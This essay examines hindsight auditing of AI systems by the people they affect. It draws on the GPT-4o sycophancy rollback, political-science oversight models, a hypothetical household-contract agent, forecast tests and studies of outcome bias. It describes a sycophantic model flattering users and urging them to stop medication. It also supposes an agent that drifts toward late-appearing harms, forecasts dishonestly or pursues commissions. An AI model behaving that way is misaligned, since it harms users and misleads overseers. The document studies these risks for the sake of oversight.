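# Hindsight auditing of AI actions by the people they affect

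## What hindsight auditing is and why anyone would rely on it

A hindsight audit is a check on an AI system's action after its results have appeared. It relies on the people affected to notice problems and submit complaints, harm reports or bad ratings. The alternative is prior approval, in which a person judges a proposed action before the AI carries it out. No one reads a chatbot's answers before its users do, so for many everyday uses of AI, any human check has to come afterward.

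One of the best-documented cases is OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

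Users noticed within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for virtually any idea a user put forward. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes more serious cases, in which replies encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

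OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. Those reactions were largely immediate feedback, the ratings people give at the end of an interaction, before anyone knows its results. The same kind of feedback had helped skew the model during training.

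This was an easy case for hindsight auditing. The fault was plain from the text of the replies, affected all kinds of users, made for funny screenshots, and could be removed by a software rollback. Dai and colleagues call the catch "lucky" for this reason, and compare it with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described severe mental health crises that seemed to have grown out of weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those reports led to no comparably decisive step. It is also unclear how far the public complaints drove the rollback, since OpenAI was watching its own usage data that weekend as well. And most of the complaints concerned the replies themselves. Someone who is told to stop his medication can post the reply at once, but the effects of stopping take longer to appear.

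### The audit chain

An affected person is anyone who bears the results of an AI's action, whether or not they used the AI. The wife of the man who stopped his medication is an example. The audit chain is the series of steps between a harm to such a person and its correction: harm, noticing, attribution, report, aggregation, and action.

Hindsight auditing requires the harm to leave a trace that somebody could perceive, such as a wrong charge on a bank statement. If an AI passes over a better offer, there is no such trace. Somebody then has to notice the trace and recognise it as a harm, which is hard for a person whom a chatbot has just called a genius. They also have to establish that a particular AI action caused the harm. This was trivial with the GPT‑4o update, because the offending text appeared in a chat window under the product's name, but a loan applicant who is refused may not know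 that an algorithm was involved.

The person must then make a report, which requires knowing where to send it, thinking it worth the trouble, and including enough detail for a stranger to check. Next, someone has to aggregate the reports. Dai and colleagues point out that one bad experience need not mean the system is at fault, but many similar ones may. Their proposal, aggregated individual reporting, would give an organisation the standing job of collecting and reading the reports. Finally, whoever has power over the system must change or withdraw it soon enough to spare the next person.

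If any of these links breaks, the harm goes uncorrected. This is awkward for the overseer, who hears nothing whether a link has broken or the system is harmless.

Regulators already rely on the chain. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes a convergence on oversight after release. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them on the market and report serious incidents, and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST calls for continuous monitoring and controlled decommissioning. The paper's list of what institutions must be able to do closely matches the chain above, but adds preserving evidence, because without logs nobody can attribute a harm that comes to light eight months later. The paper also notes that researchers have rarely checked whether these legal duties take effect when a deployed system causes harm.

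### Why wait for the results

The simplest reason to rely on hindsight auditing is that a result is often easier to judge than a plan. Few people can tell whether a proposed change to their pension is sound, but most can tell whether the payment arrived. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argue in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that a legislature loses much of the benefit of delegating to an expert agency if it monitors the agency closely. Plans also become harder to judge as the agent becomes more skilled. In the extreme case, which one might call an efficient agent, the overseer cannot predict the agent's errors or improve its plans in ways that would better serve the agent's own goals, so reviewing those plans before approving them would catch little.

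Judging actions before their consequences are visible can even do harm. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews models of elections in which voters easily see what a politician does but see the consequences late or unclearly. The politician then has a reason to pander, which means doing what is popular while knowing it will fail or do harm. In some of these models, voters do better when they see less of what the politician does. A chatbot that learns from clicks on its replies is in a rather similar position. OpenAI's own diagnosis, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, fits the comparison well.

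Affected people also see things that no test covered. Testers write tests for the failures they can imagine, but users bring their own jobs, illnesses and families to the system, and they know some facts about their situation that the AI does not. Dai and colleagues describe reports as a way to surface "unknown unknowns". After its own tests missed the fault, OpenAI acknowledged that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that pre-launch evaluations can miss.

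Hindsight auditing also saves the overseer time. Prior approval takes as long for a harmless action as for a harmful one, and nearly all actions may be harmless. Under a hindsight audit, the overseer spends time mainly when something goes wrong. But much of the work just shifts to the affected people, who now have to do the watching and who also bear the harm until the correction arrives.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

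Political scientists were arguing over this bargain long before anyone applied it to AI. The standard terms, "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight, come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which answered the complaint that the US Congress neglects its duty to supervise federal agencies. *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021) explains the distinction. In police patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations and hoping to deter them, as in the yearly budget hearings. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of straying from what Congress wanted, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

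McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators would prefer alarms to patrols, for reasons that Parker and Dull (2013) summarise in *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*. Patrols take time that a member of Congress could spend on something else, and they can miss violations. Alarms leave the work of looking for them to other people. A Congress that seems idle may therefore be supervising well, having placed "fire-alarm boxes on street corners" and gone back to its other business.

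Wilhelm and colleagues' example is more troubling than the theory. In 2014, news outlets and an inspector general reported long waits for care at some veterans' hospitals, and deaths among the veterans on the waiting lists. Congress responded with broad investigations and a new law, so the alarm did bring in the overseer, but only after people had died while waiting for care.

Congress also does not answer every alarm. Parker and Dull studied House investigations of alleged executive misconduct from 1947 to 2004 and found more investigations when different parties held the presidency and Congress. Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, used 13 million public comments on proposed agency rules and also found that members of Congress respond selectively.

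A deeper objection is that the person who hears an alarm may learn little from it, because informants have interests of their own and some will lie. Lupia and McCubbins modeled when listening to them is worthwhile. In their model, a principal (the legislature) must choose between an agency's proposal and the status quo. Both are points on a line, and the principal wants whichever is closer to her own ideal point, but she does not know where the proposal lies. An informant, the model's fire alarm, does know, and tells her either that the proposal is better for her than the status quo or that it is worse. With probability *v* a third party then reveals the truth, and an informant who has lied incurs a penalty *t*. The principal may also spend resources to investigate for herself before she accepts or rejects the proposal.

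The informant's expected penalty for lying is thus *t* × *v*. The most he can gain is the distance between the proposal and the status quo, because replacing one with the other cannot bring the outcome closer to his ideal by more than that. If the distance is less than *t* × *v*, he expects to lose by lying. A principal who hears "better" can therefore rule out any proposal that is slightly worse for her than the status quo, but not one that is much worse, because the informant's gain from lying may then exceed the expected penalty.

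Lupia and McCubbins find four conditions that help a legislator learn from an informant's alarm: the informant faces a penalty for lying, the informant wants roughly what she wants, someone may verify the message, or an informed party has visibly spent resources to act. For example, an agency that has spent heavily to make a proposal presumably expects a change large enough to justify it. Apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. If all four are missing, she learns nothing from the alarm, and if investigating for herself also takes too many resources, delegation amounts to abdication.

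Some complaints about AI meet these conditions better than others. A complaint that comes with a full transcript is easy to verify, and one that took an afternoon to write is somewhat credible because of the effort alone. A thumbs-up takes almost no effort and carries no penalty for the person who gives it. Feedback can also be biased without anyone lying. Cameron and Gordon describe a 2003 analysis by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which an agency's clients complain when it wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one, much as students protest only the grades that are too low. Chatbot users may likewise keep quiet about praise they don't deserve.

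The model also makes two assumptions that favor alarms and matter for AI. The first is that the informant already knows the truth, so the noticing and attribution links hold by assumption. The second is that the alarm rings while the principal can still keep the status quo, whereas a hindsight audit begins after the AI has acted.

### An agent that manages household contracts

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that manages electricity, broadband, phone and insurance contracts for many households. Each customer authorizes the agent to compare offers, switch suppliers and negotiate renewals for their home. It does not ask before each change, because customers pay to avoid thinking about these things. It reads every clause of every tariff, and it has learned from thousands of negotiations which suppliers give way and when. No customer can check its judgment about the contracts, and paying staff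 to do so would bankrupt the company.

The agent has much less information about the households. One customer plans to move out in the spring and has told nobody, so a cheap two-year contract with an exit fee is a bad deal for her. Another customer's mother lives upstairs and has an emergency pendant that works only over the old phone line. Neither fact is in any document the agent has. The mother has never used the agent and may not know it exists, but she is still an affected person.

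The company relies on a hindsight audit. When something looks wrong on a bill, customers complain through an app. Staff pool the complaints, reverse bad switches where they can, and adjust the agent. This may work very well when a tariff turns out to be too expensive on the next monthly bill.

Hindsight auditing works less well for other harms. Reporting latency, the time between the AI's action and the first report of its harm, can run to years when the harm comes from an insurance exclusion that nobody reads until the kitchen floods. Some harm is irreversible, meaning that no later correction or compensation can undo it. If the mother falls during the week when her pendant is dead, restoring the phone line comes too late. Harm is also hard to attribute when it has several possible causes. A high January bill, for example, might come from the new tariff or from a cold month. And if the company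 trains the agent on complaints, the agent may drift towards contracts whose harms appear late or never, so that the complaint record improves while the service gets worse.

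## What a bad outcome says about the decision behind it

Suppose that in October the household agent fixes a customer's electricity price for a year, and market prices then fall all winter. By March she complains, correctly, that she is paying too much. The agent may still have decided well, since nobody knew in October which way prices would go. If they had risen, the same contract would have looked like a good decision.

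A hindsight audit begins with results, so it needs a way to trace a bad result back to the decision behind it. An overseer can often find an ordinary contractor's mistake by rereading the paperwork, but that does not work with an efficient agent.

### Efficient agents

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines two kinds of efficiency, each relative to a particular person and domain. An agent is epistemically efficient if you cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should expect to predict that it will overestimate by 10%, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct its estimate. An agent is instrumentally efficient if its plans do at least as well as the best plan you can think of, judged by the agent's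 own preferences. Such an agent may serve you very badly if its preferences differ from yours.

The nearest familiar example of epistemic efficiency is the short-term price of a heavily traded stock. Someone who believes he can reliably predict 10% moves in large American companies a month ahead is almost certainly wrong. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book on superintelligence, explains why: people who know something trade on it, and their trades move the price until the knowledge can no longer earn a profit. Prices still crash, so the market is sometimes wrong, but people can't reliably predict when or in which direction.

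Chess is a better comparison for instrumental efficiency than markets, because markets do not choose plans. If a strong chess program makes a move that looks foolish to an ordinary player, he should conclude that he has missed something. This holds only when the gap in skill is large. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an opponent who is only moderately better than you will still make blunders that you correctly recognize. Efficiency is also relative. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is efficient compared with most people but not compared with the chess program Stockfish.

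Arbital's entry, which predates today's AI agents, describes instrumentally efficient agents as unknown outside very limited domains. An agent can be efficient in one domain and perform poorly in another. The household agent, for example, might be efficient relative to its customers at reading tariffs but very bad at predicting which of them is about to move.

An efficient agent still makes errors. Its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms will be wrong, and some of its electricity contracts will cost too much. The overseer cannot find these errors beforehand, but anyone with a bill can see afterwards that a contract cost too much. But one visible error proves little. The March bill shows that the contract cost more than waiting would have, not that anyone could have told the agent so in October.

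### Testing forecasts against results

The overseer can get further by asking the agent for forecasts. Before each switch, the agent states the probability *p* that the switch will fail, under a definition that the company has fixed in advance: say, that the household pays more over the year than it would have on its old contract. Afterwards the company records *y*, which is 1 if the switch failed and 0 if it did not. The forecast error is *y* − *p*. If the agent's forecasts are honest and efficient, then

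E[*y* − *p* | *x*] = 0

for any fact *x* that people knew when the agent made the forecast. In words, the errors average zero, and they still average zero if one looks only at homes with electric heating, or only at customers over 70. Suppose they did not, and switches failed more often than promised in homes with electric heating. Anyone who knew which homes had electric heating could then have predicted that the agent was too optimistic about them. An efficient agent would have made that correction itself.

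If an agent makes 1,000 independent decisions with a promised failure rate of 5%, the expected number of failures is 50. The standard deviation, which measures the typical variation due to chance, is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9. If 80 decisions fail, that is 30 more than expected, or about 4.4 standard deviations. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% would have 80 or more failures in roughly one of every 30,000 such batches.

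A single failure is very weak evidence of how often an agent fails. Suppose an agent is promised to fail 5% of the time but may actually fail 8% of the time. A failure multiplies the odds in favor of the 8% rate by 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6, so someone who gave 10 to 1 odds that the agent keeps its promise should still give about 6 to 1. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the 8% rate by about 0.97. Over 1,000 cases with 80 failures, these factors multiply to about 3,200 to 1 in favor of the 8% rate. But if the agent really does fail 8% of the time, reaching even 20 to 1 takes about 370 cases on average, so a household with four contracts cannot run this test by itself.

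The total can also match the forecast when the individual forecasts are bad. Suppose exactly 50 switches fail, as forecast, but 40 of them are among the 500 homes with electric heating and only 10 are among the other 500. Each group should have had about 25 failures. Both counts are off by about 3.1 standard deviations, in opposite directions, so the agent evidently ignored something it could have known.

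Two conditions are easy to break. First, the fact *x* has to date from before the result. If the company looks only at homes whose boiler later broke down, an honest forecaster will always look too optimistic, because nobody knew in October which boilers would break. Second, the company has to count every decision, or a random sample of them. Tests on streams of complaints need more care, because nobody knows how many harmed customers didn't complain.

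The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and decisions by a single AI agent often are not. Suppose the agent has placed its customers with small suppliers, 20 to a supplier, and that all 20 switches fail whenever a supplier collapses. The 1,000 decisions then amount to only 50 independent cases. At the promised 5% failure rate, two or three suppliers would be expected to collapse, and 80 failures means that four did. At that rate, four or more would collapse by chance about one time in four.

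Much weaker correlations between cases make the count of failures nearly as unreliable as evidence. If every pair among *n* decisions has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the count grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. At ρ = 0.01, which is too small for anyone to notice in a list of cases, the standard deviation rises from 6.9 to about 23, and 80 failures are only 1.3 standard deviations above expectation. Counting over several winters helps, but adding more households in the same winter hardly does, since they share the same weather and market.

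Correlated risks can also make an agent's decisions look better than they were. Arbital mentions strategies for selling options that earn money steadily until they lose everything. An agent that saved each household a little by exposing all of them to the same rare collapse would have a spotless record until the collapse.

### Luck, mistakes, dishonesty and goals

Even 80 clearly independent failures do not show what went wrong. Economists had the same problem when they tried to test whether stock markets are efficient. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, Fama (2013) calls it the joint hypothesis problem.

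The basic test resembles the one for forecasts. An economist regresses a stock's returns on things investors already knew at the start of each period. If the market is efficient and the return investors expect for holding the stock is constant, every slope should be zero. A nonzero slope could mean that prices failed to reflect available information. It could also mean that investors demanded a higher return when the stock was riskier, in which case the market was efficient and the economist's assumption of a constant return was wrong. Fama writes that the failed test leaves both possibilities open. Showing that prices are wrong requires a theory of what the right price would be, and the data can only test that theory together with the claim that the market is efficient.

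Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives the best-known case. Under the Capital Asset Pricing Model, a stock's expected return depends only on how strongly the stock moves with the market. Researchers have found evidence that this model and market efficiency are not both true, but they cannot tell from it which of the two to give up.

In a hindsight audit, the agent's own forecast replaces the pricing model, and the overseer has to assume that the agent believes it. A bad result may mean that the agent was unlucky, made a mistake, stated a forecast it did not believe, or pursued a goal other than the customer's.

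Enough independent cases rule out luck as the explanation for bad results. With an ordinary agent, the most plausible explanation is then usually a mistake, and the company can look for it. But if an efficient agent's bad results persist, a mistake doesn't explain them either. The first bad winter may have surprised everybody, but by the second, people know the results of the first. If customers can see from last year's complaints that a supplier raises its prices after six months, an efficient agent can see it too. If it keeps choosing that supplier and promising savings, it is no longer plausible that it has failed to notice.

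The remaining explanations are that the agent is dishonest or that it has the wrong goals, and comparing its forecasts with its choices helps to separate them. If the agent keeps promising savings that don't appear, its forecasts are dishonest. If it correctly forecasts that a supplier will cost more than a rival and chooses that supplier anyway, it is honest but has a different goal, perhaps earning the commission that the supplier pays. Because an agent like this would pass a test of its forecasts, the overseer must also compare its results with those of the alternatives that were available.

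Arbital uses the same reasoning in the other direction. Its example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips. If someone claims that it would follow plan X, and we can think of a plan Y that makes more paperclips, we should doubt the claim. If it does choose X, then either Y has a flaw we missed or X is better than it looks. In an audit, the overseer doesn't know the agent's goal, but has watched it choose X many times and has seen that X turned out worse for customers than Y. The overseer should therefore drop the assumption that the agent was trying to serve them.

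This inference is only as good as the comparison with Y. A rival supplier that looks cheaper may be one that would have refused half the customers. A different goal also doesn't have to be sinister, since the company may have trained the agent to care about price and forgotten about reliability.

The inference also depends on the agent being efficient, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, doubts that this property deserves so much attention. In a comment under the Arbital entry, he writes that he has seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on it. Real systems are smarter than people in some ways and not in others, and he thinks neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. On his view, efficiency is enough to produce many interesting phenomena, but almost none of them require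 it. He adds that the safety problem becomes easier if one assumes efficiency. The person replying to him defends the expectation that enough cognitive power will bring efficiency, but concedes that people often assume more of it than their conclusions need.

For hindsight auditing, Christiano seems right about the threshold, since an agent can do great harm long before it is efficient. The household agent needs no superhuman skill to cut off an emergency pendant. His remark about the easier problem also fits, because a persistent pattern of harm from a fully efficient agent points to its goals or its honesty. If the agent is instead brilliant at tariffs but careless about phone lines, the same pattern might be an honest mistake, and an agent with bad goals could hide behind that possibility. But the inference does not require perfect efficiency, because the excuse of an honest mistake gradually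 weakens as mistakes of that kind become rarer.

### What only the affected person knows

The customer who plans to move in the spring can predict an error that the agent cannot, so the agent is not efficient relative to her on this one question, however good it is with tariffs. Her private knowledge is what she knows about her own situation that the agent does not.

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that, besides scientific knowledge of general rules, there is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", and that here nearly every individual has an advantage over all others. He added that such knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decisions that depend on it, or at least takes an active part in them. People who hire an agent so that they can stop thinking about their contracts have given up their part in those decisions.

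In finance, a market is strong-form efficient if its prices reflect even what only insiders know, so private knowledge gives no advantage. In the weaker, semi-strong form, prices reflect everything public, but an insider can still profit from knowing about a merger before the company announces it. An AI agent that had learned everything on record about its customers would be like a semi-strong efficient market. Its errors would average zero given any public fact, but a customer could still use private information to predict the agent's errors about her.

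Suppose a two-year contract saves £120 for a household that stays put and costs £200 in exit fees for one that moves, and that 10% of households move. The agent has the 10% figure but can't tell which households will move. It forecasts an average saving of 0.9 × £120 − 0.1 × £200 = £88, which will be accurate over thousands of homes. A customer who is moving knows that she will lose £200. Her complaint will never appear in the company's statistics as a forecasting failure, although the contract was plainly a bad one for her.

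To catch such a miss beforehand, a person has to know that a decision is under way and that a fact she knows bears on it. Often she knows only part of what matters. A daughter whose mother lives upstairs knows about the pendant but may not know that a new broadband contract ends the old phone line, while the agent knows about the phone line but has never heard of the pendant. Nobody may connect the two facts until the pendant stops working, so this kind of harm is well suited to an audit after the event, provided that someone survives it and can report it.

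The agent could also ask customers whether they plan to move. The question takes a few seconds to answer, and in the example it would prevent a £200 loss for one household in ten, so it is worth an average of £20 per household. An efficient agent that wanted to help its customers would ask. A first complaint about a pendant is weak evidence against the agent, since it may rest on a fact that the agent had no way to know. After 50 such complaints, an agent that still does not ask about pendants is open to the suspicion described above.

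### How people judge a decision once they know the result

A careful overseer would treat one bad result as weak evidence and wait for more. Experiments suggest most people give it far more weight.

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that a judge can learn from a result something about what the decision maker knew. If a physician had information that the judge lacks, a death on the operating table makes it more likely that the risk was high and that the physician should have seen it. They think results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Someone auditing an AI that may not be honest is in a similar position. To test whether people give results more weight than this justifies, they designed experiments in which the judge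 already knew everything relevant that the decision maker knew, so the result should have made no difference to the judgment.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one story, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched stories, success raised the rating by 0.70. The researchers asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings were still higher when the outcome was good.

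Readers of a medical story could suspect that the physician knew more than they were told, so Baron and Hershey turned to gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled and won, students rated the decision 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30, and when he gambled and lost, −6.5. Their ratings also depended on how a gamble he declined would have turned out. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Customers who can look up what a rival tariff would have cost them may well judge the household agent in the same way.

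In the last experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let another student choose between decks of cards for them. Some read that the other student had drawn from a deck of unknown composition and lost, then sensibly switched to an ordinary deck and lost again. Others read that the student had won with the unknown deck, switched for no good reason, and won again. Although the loser had reasoned better, 3 of the students who read about the loser became more willing to hand over the choice and 12 became less willing. Among those who read about the winner, 13 became more willing and 1 less.

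This famous effect has held up in a much larger study than the earlier experiments with 20 students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass story with 692 people online, with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two endings. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations.

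The replication also found, as the original had not, that most of the online participants thought results should count in judging a decision. Only 44 thought they probably or definitely should not. Those 44 also showed the bias, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few people. "Bias" may not be the right word for the others, since they were applying a standard they openly held. Either way, many customers who are asked in an audit whether the agent decided well will answer based on how things turned out.

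This also protects some bad decisions. If the agent cancels flood insurance for 1,000 customers to save each a small premium, and ten of their homes flood, the other 990 customers pay less and think well of the agent.

Hindsight bias differs from outcome bias in that it affects how predictable a result seems, rather than how good the decision seems. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) reported the first experiments on it. Students read a short passage about an event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the passage, while each of the others also read a final sentence saying which ending had occurred, with a different ending for each group. Students who weren't told the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2%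 among those told that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, across different events and endings, the group told that an ending had occurred rated it more likely than the group told nothing, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students told that the British had won gave more weight to the detail that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, but they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it. A third group, asked to guess how students who did not know the ending had answered, was off by 8.7 points.

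Recent attempts to repeat this work have given mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. The replication record for Fischhoff lists another failed replication from 2024. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and labor disputes, so these failures do not refute it, but they suggest that its size depends heavily on the people and the story. We therefore cannot assume that the 10.8 points would hold for customer complaints.

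Even a modest hindsight bias would interfere with the forecast test, which depends on what people knew at the time. A customer whose kitchen has flooded will tend to remember the flood as predictable, and staff who read her complaint will tend to agree. The company can avoid much of this by storing each forecast when the agent makes it, along with the information the agent had. It can then ask customers only for facts, such as what they paid and when the phone stopped working, and have the decision judged by reviewers who see that record but not the outcome.

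## Whether affected people notice the harm

A customer can report when her phone stopped working only if she noticed that it had. Many of the mistakes a household agent could make would be harder to notice. Economists have studied this problem for half a century in garages, dental practices and hospitals.

### Goods whose quality the buyer may never learn

Goods differ in when a buyer can judge them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a search good, which people inspect before they buy, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge after drinking it. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) introduced the credence good, whose quality the buyer may not know even after using it and has to take on trust.

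Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define credence goods as those where an expert knows more than the customer about the quality the customer needs. Car repair is the usual example. A mechanic both diagnoses the fault and fixes it, so he can sell a repair that the car didn't need. The driver is unlikely to find out because, as *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* explains, new brake shoes work just as well whether or not the old ones were worn. Similarly, a patient does fine after losing a healthy appendix. Buyers can also suspect a mistake where there was none. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last checkup may start to hurt, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed anything.

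A driver knows whether his car brakes after a repair, but not whether it needed the work. Sometimes he can check by inspecting the part the mechanic removed, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer note. An AI agent could similarly keep a record of the offers it turned down, but somebody would still need the skill to interpret it.

AI systems produce goods of every kind. A program that crashes is an experience good, since the user sees the error when running it. The same program may also contain a security hole, which the user will discover only if an attacker finds it. A poor investment is harder to classify. The investor can see a loss on a statement, but good investments also lose money, and a bad one can make money for years in a rising market. A needless medical test is close to a pure credence good. A patient who is relieved by a negative result may well recommend the chatbot that suggested the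 test, because she has no way to learn afterwards that she never needed it.

Which kind of good a service is also depends on who receives it. A doctor, for example, would know that the test was pointless. As an agent becomes better than everyone else at working out what people need, more of its work becomes a credence good for everyone. The main exception is work that people can judge from private knowledge. The woman wearing the emergency pendant, for example, notices the household agent's mistake as soon as she presses the button and nobody answers.

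### The missing comparison

Suppose a household paid £1,400 for electricity last year. The agent switches it to a contract that costs £1,250, when it could have had one for £1,100. The agent's choice has cost the household

£1,250 − £1,100 = £150,

but nobody sends a bill for the contract the household didn't get. The customer compares this year with last year, finds that she is £150 better off, and has no reason to complain. With these figures, the agent could waste up to £300 of her money before her bill went up at all.

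For a published tariff, she could look up the £1,100 offer if she thought of it, but this does not work for a negotiated price. Perhaps only the supplier and the agent can judge whether the supplier would have gone lower, and nobody has asked either of them.

Even people who record what happened can badly misjudge how it compares with what would have happened without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial compared work done with and without AI, a comparison missing from daily life. Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI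 to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The developers drew the wrong conclusion even though they had reported the task times themselves. They did each task only once, with or without AI, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Each developer did about 15 tasks of very different sizes, so one developer alone could hardly have detected a 19% difference. But random errors should have roughly canceled out across developers, and the average estimate was off by 39 percentage points in favor of AI. Experts in economics and machine learning, who forecast the result from a description of the study, made the same kind of mistake.

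The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. In the raw results, AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

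METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson from the first trial than the slowdown. METR (2026) later surveyed people about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work, and warned that respondents have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions accurately.

The follow-up also ran into a difficulty that any long-running audit would face. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken. People who have handed a job over gradually lose their sense of what it was like to do it themselves. A household that handed its contracts to an agent five years ago has little idea how well it would be doing without it.

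### Advice that people follow

Personal advice has the same problem, and the added difficulty that its result is often a feeling. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with a representative sample of 2,302 people. Each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT‑4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, under different instructions to the model, and a ninth talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered questions about what they had done and how they felt.

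Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, as did 62% of even those with the most severe problems. Talking about a problem temporarily lowered well-being, but by the follow-up these people did not differ from the group that had talked about hobbies.

Someone who felt better three weeks after asking for advice about his marriage could not have known that a chat about gardening would probably have helped him as much. The researchers could see this only by comparing groups. They would have needed the same comparison to find out if the advice had made everyone slightly worse off.

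On average, participants in the trial suffered no lasting harm, so it is not evidence of hidden harm. Each person had one short conversation, and a filter replaced any reply that looked dangerous. People also don't follow whatever a chatbot suggests. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. That is some protection against an agent that argues badly, but a highly capable agent could give a good argument for a bad contract.

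### Approval at the time, regret afterwards

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a harm they call disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Users are disempowered when they come to believe something false, make a value judgment that isn't really their own, or act against their own values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated the conversations, and over 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

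Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The researchers also found signs of actual harm: users had adopted a false belief and acted on it in about one conversation in 2,000, and had acted against their own values in about one in 5,500.

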